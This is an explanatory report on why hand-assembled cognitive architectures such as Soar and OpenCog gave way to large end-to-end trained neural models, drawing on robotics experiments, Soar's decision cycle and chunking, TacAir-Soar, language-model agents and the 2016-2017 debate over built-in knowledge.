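# Why hand-assembled cognitive architectures lost to large end-to-end models

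## Cognitive architectures and single trained models: the basic ideas

A cognitive architecture is a design for a complete intelligent agent. It specifies the agent's parts, what each one does and how they exchange information. Researchers have proposed such designs since the 1970s, some to explain human thought and some to build useful machines. In the 2010s, many researchers expected general AI agents to take this form, with separate parts for seeing, remembering, predicting, reasoning and acting. Large neural networks, trained as a whole on broad data, have since displaced most of these designs.

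Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares a cognitive architecture to the architecture of a building, which covers floors, rooms and doors but not the furniture or the people. A cognitive architecture likewise covers the memory stores and the format of their contents, but not the contents themselves, which change with experience. Langley uses the term narrowly, for theories of the mind whose modules usually read and write shared memories, as in Soar, a long-running architecture built on if-then rules. Many engineers use it more loosely, for any agent built from specialised parts.

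The looser sense matters more in this report. A *module* is a part of a system to which designers have given one job. An *interface* is the format in which one module passes its result to the next. In a *hand-assembled cognitive architecture*, people choose the modules, their jobs and their connections. A *monolithic model* is one large network, trained as a whole, whose internal division of labour is learned.

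### The size of the older field

Nobody has a complete list of cognitive architectures. In *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) estimated that there were around 300, at least a third of them active projects. They charted 195 that appeared in 17 sources (surveys, online catalogues and Google Scholar) and kept 84 for closer study. To qualify, an architecture needed a working implementation, at least one practical application and several peer-reviewed publications. Of the 84, 49 were still in development. Researchers had used the 84 architectures in more than 900 practical projects in total.

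These figures measure activity rather than success. A few architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, appear in most of the 17 sources, while the others get brief entries in catalogues. Few of the architectures explicitly aimed at general intelligence. Others dealt with one faculty, such as attention or emotion, or one task, such as visually inspecting surfaces.

In their survey, Kotseruba and Tsotsos divide cognitive architectures into symbolic ones, which apply explicit rules to explicit symbols; emergent ones, which resemble neural networks; and hybrids of the two. Interest in symbolic designs peaked between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, and most architectures begun after 2000 are hybrids. The field had therefore already moved well away from pure logic before large networks overtook it. Kotseruba and Tsotsos leave out the deep learning work of DeepMind and Facebook because, they say,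 it did not form a unified framework, but they predict that deep learning will play some role in future architectures.

### A robot that fetches a cup, built from modules

Suppose someone asks a household robot to fetch a cup. In a hand-assembled design, a perception module turns each camera image into a list of objects and their positions, such as "cup, on the table, 1.2 metres ahead". A memory module stores these entries so the robot can go to the shelf where it last detected a cup. A prediction module estimates the effect of an action, such as whether the cup will tip over if the gripper closes near the rim. A reasoning module uses the request, the stored entries and the predictions to choose the next step, and a control module turns that step into motor commands.

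The list of objects is the interface between perception and the later modules. Engineers can read it, test it and repair the perception module without touching the rest. But if the list has no entry for how full the cup is, no later module can take that into account.

Blomqvist, Breyer and colleagues (2020), in *Go Fetch*, describe a real robot of this kind at ETH Zurich, a two-armed machine on a wheeled base whose task is to find and pick up a banana. The robot follows preset waypoints while a detection network checks the camera image twice a second. Once the software has tracked the banana through 30 frames, it calculates the banana's position and drives the robot up to it. One arm then moves a camera through four preset views, a planner scores possible grips on the resulting 3D scan, and the arm carries out the best one within reach. A program calls these steps in a fixed order.

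The robot completed the task on video, but Blomqvist and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. The perception module outputs a single position with no measure of uncertainty, and later sightings do not correct it. If the banana falls out of the hand on the way to the drop-off point, the system does not detect it.

Errors also accumulate across modules. *Fast Perception, Planning, and Execution for a Robotic Butler* (2020) describes Care-O-Bot 3, a drinks-serving robot that succeeded 40% of the time overall although its subsystems did much better individually. For example, if five steps each succeed 83% of the time and fail independently, all five succeed together only 39% of the time. Speed was a problem too. HERB, another robot butler of that generation, had a high success rate but took 30 seconds to pick up a cup while standing still.

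### The same robot as one network

A neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. In the simplest kind of layer, each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero:

y = max(0, w·x + b)

The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. In the cup robot, the first layer receives the camera image's pixels, the words of the request and the robot's joint angles. The last layer produces motor commands, and no unit in between is labeled as a "cup detector".

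The weights start out random, so the first commands are useless. To train the network, engineers can record a person steering the robot to a cup and compare the network's command at each moment with the person's. The gap between the two is the error, E. The *gradient* gives, for every weight, the rate at which E would rise or fall if that weight grew slightly. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error,

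w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step, and it repeats this over a great many examples.

*End-to-end training* adjusts every part of a system together to reduce one error measured at the final output. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) explains that every part must be differentiable, so that the program can calculate how a small change to any weight affects the result. A hand-written rule such as "report a cup if confidence exceeds 0.5" does not meet this condition, because its output jumps from no to yes and so provides no information about how to improve the perception weights.

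In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) tested how much a robot gains when its vision and control layers are trained together. They trained a network of seven layers and about 92,000 weights to control a PR2, a two-armed research robot, on four tasks, including inserting a block into a child's shape-sorting cube. In the version closest to an ordinary modular robot, they trained the vision layers to output the target's position, then trained the control layers on that output. On the cube task, this version failed in all 27 trials at the positions used in training. When the control layers instead received the visual feature points from which the vision layers had calculated the position, the robot succeeded in 19 of 27 trials. With end-to-end training, it succeeded in 26.

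The interface largely explains the difference. The position estimate was accurate to about a centimetre, but many of the tasks allowed an error of only a few millimetres. Passing richer information across the interface accounts for the rise from 0 to 19, and joint training for the rise from 19 to 26. On the coat-hanger task, which needs less accuracy, the position-only version reached 56%, against 100% for end-to-end training. The experiment was small, with narrow tasks and a single type of robot, and even the end-to-end version began with vision layers already trained to predict positions.

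End-to-end training does not rule out modules. A designer can define modules for memory, planning and vision, connect them, and train the whole system at once. Glasmachers points out that nothing then forces the memory module to store anything, since training rewards only the final result. *Module faithfulness* is the degree to which a trained module does the job its label names. Glasmachers also doubted that joint training would work in large systems, because each added module multiplied the training effort about tenfold in toy experiments. Far larger networks have since been trained end to end, but this training still does not guarantee that a module does the job its label names.

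### Assumptions, predictions and attention

Examples alone never determine what a network should learn. Ten recordings of a robot reaching for a cup fit the rule "reach for the cup", but they may fit "reach for whatever stands left of the kettle" equally well. An *inductive bias* is an assumption built into a learning system that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) show in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* that even standard network layers contain such assumptions. A convolutional layer, common in image processing, applies the same small filter at every place in the picture, so what it learns about a cup on the left also applies to a cup on the right. A fully connected layer, in which every unit receives every pixel, has to learn the two cases separately.

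A good inductive bias reduces the number of examples a model needs, but a mistaken one rules out good solutions. Battaglia and colleagues partly attribute the appeal of structured designs in earlier decades to this need for fewer examples, since data and computing power were expensive. Once both became cheap, it made sense to use more examples in exchange for more flexible learning.

Recordings of people steering robots remain scarce, however. *Self-supervised prediction* gets around the shortage by training a network to predict hidden or future parts of its own input, which requires no human labels. In a video of an elbow pushing a cup off a table, for example, each prediction can be compared with the actual next frame, and a network that predicts such frames well must have captured something about falling in its weights. Language models learn the same way, by predicting the next word. *Vision-Language-Action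 Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of robot models, describes GR-2, which learned to generate video from 38 million web clips before it learned actions from about 40,000 robot recordings. VLA-JEPA, another model in the survey, predicts a compressed description of future frames instead of their pixels, so it doesn't have to reproduce irrelevant visual detail.

Most large models today are transformers, a type of network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as words or patches of an image, and computes three lists of numbers for each piece: a query, a key and a value. *Attention* compares the query of one piece with the keys of all the others, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

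Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Suppose the word "cup" in the request has scores of 2, 0 and 0 with three image patches after the division by √d. The patch that shows the cup then gets a weight of about 0.79 and the other two get about 0.11 each, so the result comes mostly from that patch.

Each piece of the sequence can draw on every other piece in a single step, whereas earlier recurrent networks passed information along one position at a time. The designer fixes the calculation, but the learned weights and the input determine which pieces affect which. A transformer runs several of these calculations, called "heads", in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues observed that the heads clearly learned different tasks, many of them related to the grammar or meaning of the sentence. This is an early example of *learned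 specialisation*, a division of labour that nobody designed and that forms inside a network during training.

### Three things a designer may fix by hand

Arguments for and against "hand design" often run together choices that are separable.

| What people fix | In the cup robot | What training supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The knowledge inside a module | Equations for a falling cup, or a rule that cups stand on tables | Little or nothing in that module |
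| The boundaries between modules | Perception must output a list of objects and positions | Everything inside each module |
| Only the general shape of the network | The number of layers, and the use of convolution or attention | The division of labour as well as the content |

Most disputes depend on which of these choices is meant. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, for example, Richard Sutton mainly argues against building human knowledge into programs. The experiment by Levine and colleagues concerns boundaries. All the versions learned vision and control from data, but they differed in what passed between the two and whether they were trained together. Battaglia and colleagues want to influence the general shape. Their graph network computes over objects and the links between them, but learns what those objects and links do. They call the choice between hand-engineering and end-to-end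 learning a false one, which is a fair description of their own proposal.

Real systems mixed the levels. The banana-fetching robot had a learned object detector, hand-written waypoints and camera views, and fixed boundaries between all its modules. It did not detect a dropped banana because of the hand-written order of actions, and its position estimate went uncorrected because of what the perception module passed on. If a single network replaced the whole system and performed better, the comparison would not show which of the old design choices had caused the failures, because all of them would have changed at once. Many comparisons between assembled and monolithic systems have the same problem.

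Researchers in child development have drawn similar distinctions. *Rethinking Innateness*, a 1996 book, separates inborn representations, which it treats as the strongest claim about innate knowledge, from constraints on the wiring within a brain region, the connections between regions, and the timing of development. The table leaves out timing, but designers also choose what a network learns first. Levine's team, for example, trained the vision layers before the rest.

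### How single is a monolithic model?

Luthra (2026) calls large models trained end to end, such as GPT-4V, "monolithic" in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, a position paper in favour of modules. The word fits language models well because one training process, often in several stages, produces a single set of weights that handles every request.

Robot models are harder to classify this way. Kadam and Parsa distinguish monolithic models from dual systems, in which a slow network passes internal features to a fast one that controls movement, and from hierarchies of separately trained models. They count π0, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, as monolithic even though its movement part has its own weights, because that part belongs to the same transformer and uses information from the rest at every layer. Another survey could reasonably classify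 such models differently.

A model that goes "from camera to action" can still have a lot of internal structure. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model in the same series, with about 5 billion weights, that folds laundry and operates kitchen appliances. About 4 billion of the weights belong to a network for images and language that started from Google's Gemma 3, and 860 million belong to an "action expert" that produces the movements. The action expert takes the larger network's internal signals as input, but training stops its gradients from flowing back into that network. The larger network learns from a separate error, measured on a coded version of the actions, so π0.7 is not end-to-end in the strict sense.

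Two more networks can assist π0.7 while it runs. One writes the next subtask in words, such as "open the fridge door". The other is a *world model*, which predicts how the environment will change, and it generates an image of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. Training randomly left out each kind of input, so the robot can also work without them. Reasoning and prediction are thus named parts again, joined by interfaces that a person can read. Memory has also returned in some models. Kadam and Parsa report that most robot models respond only to the present moment, but that in MemER a high-level network selects key past images for later use. People design the boundaries of these newer parts, but the knowledge inside them comes overwhelmingly from data.

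Most robot models still take in images through a vision encoder, a network trained separately beforehand. In *From Pixels to Actions*, Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026) removed the encoder and fed lightly processed pixels straight into the main network. Their model scored higher on LIBERO, a set of simulated object-handling tasks, than two encoder-based models that used the same action expert and robot data. The models also differed in size and earlier training, so Fan and colleagues do not attribute the higher score only to removing the encoder.

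Ordinary software also surrounds the weights. In *Being-0* (2025), a humanoid robot that makes coffee, a large general-purpose model describes the scene in text, works out the next subtask and issues the command put(object_name="cup"). That command starts a separate skill, which moves the arm. Chat assistants work similarly. Surrounding programs look up documents and add them to the model's input (retrieval), and run the searches or calculations that the model requests (tool use). Engineers can replace a skill, a document store or a search tool without changing the model's weights.

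## Soar and OpenCog: general agents built from symbolic parts

Soar is among the oldest cognitive architectures still in use. John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell began it in the early 1980s as a single design for many kinds of problem. Unlike the cup-fetching robot's modules, most of Soar's have no particular task. Laird's *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes a working memory for the present situation, three long-term memories (for skills, facts and past experiences), a spatial-visual system, several learning mechanisms and a fixed procedure for making decisions. Soar has no module for planning, understanding language or picking up cups, so an agent's builders add those abilities as rules and facts, without changing the underlying program.

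### One decision in Soar

Working memory consists of small statements. Each has an identifier, an attribute and a value, and together they form a graph with labelled links (*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, 2022). If the household robot is in a hallway and has to fetch a cup from the kitchen, its working memory might contain (robot ^in hallway) and (dining-room ^next-to kitchen), where ^ marks the attribute.

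Each decision cycle begins when Soar copies new data from perception and the long-term memories into working memory. Then all the rules whose conditions match working memory fire in parallel. One rule might be "if a door leads from the robot's room to another room, propose going there". The hallway has doors to a study and a dining room, so this rule fires twice and proposes two *operators*, Soar's term for possible actions, physical or mental. Other rules compare the proposals and add preferences, such as "better", "best" or "reject". When no more rules fire, the decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules turn that operator into a motor command, and the output phase sends it to the wheels.

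If nobody has written a rule for choosing between doors, the two proposals tie and Soar registers an *impasse*. It then opens a subgoal, which Laird prefers to call a substate. This is a separate workspace for breaking the tie, linked to the original one, and the same decision cycle runs inside it. The robot uses rules that describe the effect of each move to simulate going to the study, which leads nowhere, and going to the dining room, which is next to the kitchen. It marks the dining-room move "best". That preference applies to the original problem, so the decision procedure can select the move, and Soar deletes the substate.

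*Chunking* turns this detour into a new rule. It traces back through the rules that produced the result and collects the facts from the original problem that they depended on. Here the new rule would roughly be that if the goal is in room G, room A is next to G, and there is a proposal to go to A, then mark that proposal "best". Next time, the robot decides without an impasse. Because the rule has variables in place of the kitchen and the dining room, it also works for a bathroom beyond a bedroom.

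Impasses also arise when no rule proposes an operator, or when no rule carries out the selected operator. If no rule carries out "fetch", for example, the agent opens a substate and breaks the task into finding the object, going to it, picking it up and returning. Soar thus uses one mechanism to plan and divide tasks, without a separate module for either.

Chunking spares the agent from repeating its reasoning, but the new rule is only as good as that reasoning. For example, a robot with an outdated map will learn an outdated shortcut. Chunking was also an awkward way to learn plain facts. In the memoir *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) recalls that the team found a way to make chunking store them, but that Soar later replaced that method with separate memories and learning mechanisms.

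### The Common Model of Cognition

*A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), by Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom, outlines what Soar shares with ACT-R, which psychologists use to model human behaviour in detail, and with Sigma, Rosenbloom's later architecture. The outline, now called the Common Model of Cognition, has five parts: perception, motor control, working memory, a long-term memory for facts and a long-term memory for skills. The memory for skills acts on working memory in cycles that correspond to about 50 milliseconds of human thought, and each cycle selects a single deliberate action. Longer activities such as planning take many cycles and have no separate part in the outline.

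The agreement is less independent than it may seem, because Rosenbloom helped build two of the three architectures. The model also specifies the memories an agent needs, but not how the agent would fill them.

### TacAir-Soar and its 8,000 rules

The largest attempt to fill Soar's memories by hand was TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot that researchers developed between 1992 and 1997. Jones, Laird and Nielsen (1998) write in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that its most dramatic use was in a military training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War 1997, where it flew all US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 continuous hours. Taatgen and Anderson, in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures*, put the number at about 100, in a simulation with 3,700 computer-controlled vehicles. Each simulated pilot received a briefing, flew its mission without human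 control and talked to controllers and other pilots in a restricted form of English.

This took more than 8,000 rules, which the developers drew from subject experts, military doctrine and standard tactics. The rules broke large goals, such as intercepting an aircraft, into small ones, such as changing bearing. The developers did not use Soar's learning mechanism because a pilot that learned would not have served the project's goals.

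Because the team worked in simulation, they didn't have to solve low-level perception, the hardest part of building many robots. The task was still demanding. Tambe, Johnson and colleagues (1995) explain in *Intelligent Agents for Interactive Simulation Environments* that developers in such settings generally cannot arrange the environment to suit their agents or choose which aspects of behaviour will matter.

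Taatgen and Anderson consider TacAir-Soar a great practical success but doubt that it shows much about Soar. Its success may be due to clever programmers and good expert advice, and a completely different program might have flown just as believably. The system also doesn't explain how human pilots acquire their knowledge. This last limitation matters most for general agents, because few of the system's 8,000 rules would be useful in a different setting, such as a kitchen.

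### OpenCog and cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", launched OpenCog as an open-source project in 2008. OpenCog combines several very different algorithms that all read from and write to a shared knowledge graph called the AtomSpace, whereas Soar applies one decision procedure to every kind of problem.

The nodes of this graph stand for things such as "cup" or "kitchen", and its links represent the relations between them. A link can join several items, including other links, so the graph can also hold rules, goals and small programs. Truth values record how probable a statement is and how much evidence supports it, and attention values record how important an item currently is. One algorithm, Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws uncertain conclusions from the links. Another, MOSES, evolves small programs by varying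 them and keeping the best. A third spreads attention values through the graph so that the others work mainly on its relevant parts.

Each of these algorithms can get stuck. A chain of inferences, for example, soon has more possible continuations than any computer can try. Goertzel claims that the algorithms can help one another at such points, which he calls *cognitive synergy*. If the logic system cannot work out where a missing cup is likely to be, MOSES might find a pattern in past sightings and add it to the AtomSpace, and the logic system could continue from there. In Soar, an impasse leads to another round of the same decision procedure, whereas in OpenCog the help comes from a different kind of algorithm. This makes the interface more demanding, because MOSES must deliver its pattern in a form that the logic system can use, with a truth value defined the same way in both.

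The early demonstrations were modest. In 2008, Goertzel and colleagues described virtual dogs in the online world Second Life that learned tricks such as fetching through imitation and reward. The dogs ran on software from Novamente, the company whose code became the starting point for OpenCog. Much of the larger design was not implemented. *Engineering General Intelligence* (2014), a two-volume book by Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller, explains how the parts would combine into a human-level agent, and in 2017 Goertzel published a mathematical account of cognitive synergy. Neither these works nor the dog demonstration tests the claim. A test would compare the connected algorithms with the same algorithms working separately, on problems where one alone gets stuck.

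Goertzel's team has since redesigned the software as OpenCog Hyperon, which it described in a 2023 paper. Hyperon keeps the shared graph but can spread it over many machines. It adds a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are part of the graph and can inspect and rewrite one another. Neural networks, including language models, can serve as components. The project released an alpha version in 2024, which gave developers a language and a knowledge store for building agents, but the team had not yet built the human-level agent it planned.

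### Knowledge, symbols and new tasks

Someone has to supply what a symbolic agent knows. Soar can load existing databases such as WordNet, a network of English words and their meanings, and an agent can deliberately store facts as it works. But Soar has no automatic way to learn general facts, and its agents have no large body of common sense. Laird leaves open whether the agents only lack the content or whether Soar's memories could not represent and use it. Soar's memories have held millions of items while its agents still reacted in real time, so storage and speed are not the problem.

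Turning perception into symbols is a separate problem. In Soar's spatial-visual system, filters convert a scene into statements such as "object o45 has the shape of a box" or "object o45 is to the left of object o65". Because the system also keeps the 3D scene, an agent can infer that an object is still there when a robot arm hides it from the camera. But Soar has no built-in ability to learn perceptual categories, so its builders must provide categories such as "box" in some other way, and its rules, like the cup robot's, can't use anything that perception leaves out.

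Rosie, a Soar agent under development since 2011, learns new tasks from a person who explains them in restricted English, and it generalises from a single lesson. It has learned more than 60 games and puzzles this way, including tic-tac-toe and sudoku, as well as delivery tasks for a mobile robot. Yet Laird concedes that Rosie makes little progress without close human guidance and cannot learn new abstract concepts by itself.

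Laird also graded Soar on 15 capabilities of a human-like agent, giving it eight grades of "yes", five of "partial" and two of "no". The two "no" grades were for a sense of self and for core and commonsense knowledge. Laird admits that a harsher judge would lower many of the "yes" grades to "partial", because a few successful examples do not show that a capability extends to every task. He writes that essential elements still seem to be missing after 40 years of work.

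### Theories of the mind and useful machines

Many of these shortcomings matter less if the aim was to explain human thought. Taatgen and Anderson treat cognitive architectures as theories of cognition, and by that standard a program that makes human mistakes can be better than one that makes none. For example, ACT-R used to keep unfinished goals in a stack, a list from which a program recovers the next goal without effort or error. But when people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, their errors depend on how long ago they last thought about a goal. A memory that fades can explain this pattern, so ACT-R's developers removed the perfect stack, which could not. The stack was useful engineering, and a problem-solving benchmark would have given them no reason to remove it.

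This defence suits ACT-R best, because Soar's developers have mainly built AI agents and OpenCog's stated aim is general machine intelligence. Theories also need to be tested, and Taatgen and Anderson acknowledge the criticism that an architecture with enough adjustable parts can fit any experimental result. They favour models that need little task-specific knowledge and can predict the results of new experiments, but concede that general prediction was not yet possible.

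Rosenbloom defends the work as exploration. In the memoir, he judges an architecture by whether it functions, how much it covers, how simple it is and how much insight it provides, and he admits that experiments sometimes seemed like afterthoughts added for publication. Researchers held several workshops on how to evaluate cognitive architectures rigorously, but in Rosenbloom's view none truly succeeded. Benchmark scores may well fail to capture what matters in such work, but without an agreed alternative, outsiders cannot easily tell a promising architecture from a stalled one. By the late 1990s, Rosenbloom saw few ways left to make Soar simpler and more elegant, which contributed to burnout and a ten-year break from cognitive architectures that ended with Sigma.

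Soar's developers have also planned a more direct comparison with neural networks. In 2022, Laird described a project to build a single agent that learns Atari games, hypothesizing that it could learn orders of magnitude faster than pure deep reinforcement learning (neural networks that learn from reward). The agent would start with general knowledge of 2D games, so any speed advantage would come partly from knowledge that people had supplied.

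### Language models inside Soar and Sigma

Large language models contain much of the everyday knowledge that Soar lacked. The Soar group's publications include work from 2022 on prompting a language model to help an agent learn tasks.

An impasse is a natural moment to consult such a model. *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models* (Joshi and Ustun, 2023) proposes a design in which the agent opens a substate, sends the model several prompts about its goal and situation, and scores the replies against its own knowledge. If the agent cannot perform the suggested action, it reaches another impasse and asks the model for simpler steps. The architecture always makes the final choice. The paper reports no results for this design, and Sigma, the intended test bed, would have needed extensions first. But Joshi and Ustun cite some evidence from STARS, an existing Soar-based system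 that collects replies from a language model, then analyses and repairs them. In its evaluation, letting the language model select the final action did not improve task completion.

*Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration*, a 2023 paper by Laird, Wray and colleagues, suggests a transformer that learns from the agent's own experience. It would monitor working memory, learn to predict the next percept, thought or action, and place its predictions where Soar's rules could use them. The researchers concede that existing architectures had yet to show this kind of learning, which generalises by similarity and depends on context. One considerable obstacle is that working memory is a changing graph, while standard transformers take a sequence as input. Others are that continual training may erase earlier knowledge and that one agent's experience may be too little to learn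 from. As a fallback, the researchers imagine a robot that works eight hours a day and retrains its transformer on stored experiences while it "sleeps".

Later projects use language models to produce rules. In *CogRec* (2025), a recommendation system built on Soar, an impasse triggers a request to a language model, and chunking stores the solution as a permanent rule. *NL2GenSym* (2025) presents a way to generate Soar rules from plain-language descriptions. Such methods could greatly reduce the kind of labour that went into writing TacAir-Soar's 8,000 rules. But chunking does not check facts, so if the language model gives a false answer and nothing catches it, the agent may keep the error as a rule.

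### The old vocabulary around a language model

Other researchers put the language model at the centre and arranged the older components around it. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) presents a framework called CoALA and begins by comparing language models to the rules in early symbolic systems. A rule specifies a way to change a string of symbols, while a language model assigns probabilities to many possible changes or additions to a text. The control methods that once organised rules might therefore also organise language models. CoALA describes an agent by its memories, its possible actions and its decision procedure. Some actions affect the outside world, while others retrieve memories, reason or store what the agent has learned. The decision procedure proposes, evaluates and selects actions in a loop, much as Soar does.

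| Part of the agent | In Soar | In a typical language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A graph of symbols | The model's current input and the surrounding program's variables |
| Facts | A separate graph | The model's weights, often with a document store |
| Experiences | A snapshot after each decision | A searchable record of past events |
| Skills | Rules | The model's weights and the surrounding program's code |
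| Proposing and evaluating actions | Separate sets of rules | Often the same model with different prompts |

The model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so the memory software stores lasting memories of new events outside the model. A typical program saves notes about past events and converts each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. When a new question arrives, the program finds the notes with the most similar numbers and copies them into the model's input. Generative Agents, a 2023 simulation of a small town, also ranks notes by how recent and important they are. Laird and colleagues observe that such a memory produces lasting changes in behaviour without changing the model. Soar similarly ranks the facts in its memory by how recently and often the agent has used them and how closely they relate to the current situation.

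Results from tools, including proof checkers, enter the model's input in the same way. Some agents also write their own tools. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, writes small programs, saves those that work and reuses them later. This resembles chunking, except that Voyager tests its programs in the game, while chunking derives a rule from a trace of earlier reasoning.

The parts keep their old names, but one network now interprets the request, supplies facts, proposes actions and often evaluates them. This removes much of the labour of building Soar agents, since nobody has to write a rule for every situation or define every category in advance. But the parts are no longer independent. If the network wrongly treats the study as leading to the kitchen, it may propose that route and then approve it. Calling the second answer an "evaluation" does not guarantee that this part of the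 system actually evaluates the route.

Detecting when an agent lacks knowledge also becomes harder with a language model. The review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes how Soar represents a tie, a conflict or a missing choice as a specific type of impasse. A language model has no such built-in signal. It can produce a fluent answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge, and its training affects how often it outputs "I don't know" instead. Builders who want an agent to stop when stuck must add a test for missing knowledge or rely on the model's own judgement.

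In 2025, Laird's group identified design patterns that recur in pre-transformer architectures and looked for them in language-model agents. They used the missing patterns to predict what researchers would work on next. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) recommends older designs because people can interpret them more easily than arbitrary arrangements and already know something about how well they work. The paper also considers letting language models discover their own agent designs, but objects that this could sacrifice both advantages.

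## The 2016–2017 debate over what to build in

People had to supply most of what a Soar agent knew. By 2016, deep networks were learning to recognise objects and play video games with very little supplied in advance, and some cognitive scientists asked what these networks still lacked. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues answered with a list of ingredients they considered essential to human learning. DeepMind replied in 2017. Later results are relevant to many of the claims both sides made about what networks could learn.

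### The ingredients

Two of the ingredients appear in infancy. *Intuitive physics* is a basic grasp of how objects behave. At two months, babies expect objects to persist, to move along smooth paths and not to pass through one another. On one account, people run a rough mental simulation, much like the physics engine in a video game. *Intuitive psychology* is the understanding that others have goals and beliefs. Someone who blocks another person from reaching a box appears to be hindering them, but is helping if the box holds something dangerous that the other person doesn't know about. Lake and colleagues argue that a learner relying on surface cues would need a new exception for every such case, whereas one that represents goals and beliefs would not.

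The other three concern learning. A *causal model* represents the process that produced what the learner observes. *Compositionality* means building new ideas by recombining familiar parts. For example, someone might understand an unfamiliar vehicle as two wheels, a platform and handlebars. *Learning-to-learn* means using earlier tasks to learn later ones faster.

The paper is "agnostic with regards to the origins of the key ingredients", which could be innate, learned or programmed. It doesn't require a separate module for each ingredient or propose a complete agent design like Soar.

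### Handwritten characters and Bayesian Program Learning

The first test problem uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems, each drawn 20 times. A learner sees one example of an unfamiliar character and must recognise another example of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. In four other tasks, the learner must divide a character into pen strokes, draw a new example of it, invent a character that suits a given alphabet, and invent one freely.

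Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, had already built a system for all five tasks, called Bayesian Program Learning (BPL). It represents each character as a small program for drawing it. To invent a character, BPL works as follows:

1. It picks a number of strokes, and a number of smaller movements within each stroke, according to how common those numbers are in known alphabets.
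2. It picks each movement from a learned library, with probabilities that depend on the previous movement, and sets its size and shape.
3. It places each stroke independently, or at the start, at the end or along the length of an earlier stroke.
4. To draw one example, it adds small variations to the strokes, shifts and stretches the whole character, and converts the pen's path into ink.

For one drawing, the probabilities multiply:

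P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) · P(θ | ψ) · P(I | θ)

Here ψ is the general program for the character, θ the pen movements of one particular drawing, and I the resulting image. To recognize a character, BPL searches for programs that could have produced the example, adjusts the best ones to fit each candidate image, and chooses the candidate they explain best.

BPL had an error rate of 3.3% on the recognition task, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a convolutional network. When the researchers limited it to a single stroke per character, which removed most of its compositionality, its error rate rose to 14.0%. They also asked judges to tell BPL's drawings from people's. The judges were right 52% of the time for new examples of a character and 49% for new characters in the style of an alphabet, where guessing would give 50%. When the judges watched the strokes appear in order, they were right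 59% of the time.

The comparison with networks was somewhat uneven because BPL learned from recordings of pen movements as well as images, while the networks had only the images. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) also notes that the drawing test does not measure whether a model's drawings are as varied as people's. Omniglot may understate human variety, because its contributors were copying characters as accurately as they could.

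### Frostbite

The second test problem is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo before time runs out. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) had learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen and the score alone, reaching human level or better on 29. On Frostbite, it scored less than 10% of a professional player's result after 924 hours of play, while the professional had practised for about two hours. Later versions of DQN reached 83% and 96% of the professional's result, but the version that reached 83% was still below 3.5% after two hours of play.

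Two of the paper's authors also tried the game. After watching two minutes of expert play, they scored 7,810 and 6,710 within 20 minutes, compared with the professional's average of 4,335. The test was small and informal, but the gap in practice time is very large. Lake and colleagues also point out that a person can switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every ice floe exactly once, while DQN would need retraining.

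An obvious objection is that people bring years of experience to the game, while DQN starts from nothing. The paper accepts this and discusses how a machine could acquire an equally rich starting point. Evolution could change the brain's structure, but gradient descent only adjusts the weights of a structure that someone has already chosen, so building the ingredients from scratch this way "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available".

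### DeepMind's two positions

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues argue that the space of possible designs is vast and probably contains few that reach general intelligence, so it makes sense to study the brain, the only known example. They write that the brain has distinct but interacting systems for functions such as memory, language and cognitive control, rather than learning by one global principle applied throughout a uniform network.

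Hassabis and colleagues give examples of AI systems that borrowed from this organisation. DQN stores past experiences and learns from them again later, an idea inspired by how the hippocampus replays memories. The differentiable neural computer has a network that reads from and writes to a separate memory, and training adjusts the whole system end to end. MERLIN, a later DeepMind agent, continued in this direction with separate parts for perception, prediction and memory. But Hassabis and colleagues treat the brain as a guide rather than a requirement, because what matters in engineering is whether a system works.

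That paper's four authors also signed DeepMind's direct reply to Lake's group, a 19-author commentary titled *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). In it, Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues accept the list of ingredients and agree that agents need rich internal models, but they want agents to learn those models with as little hand-engineering as possible.

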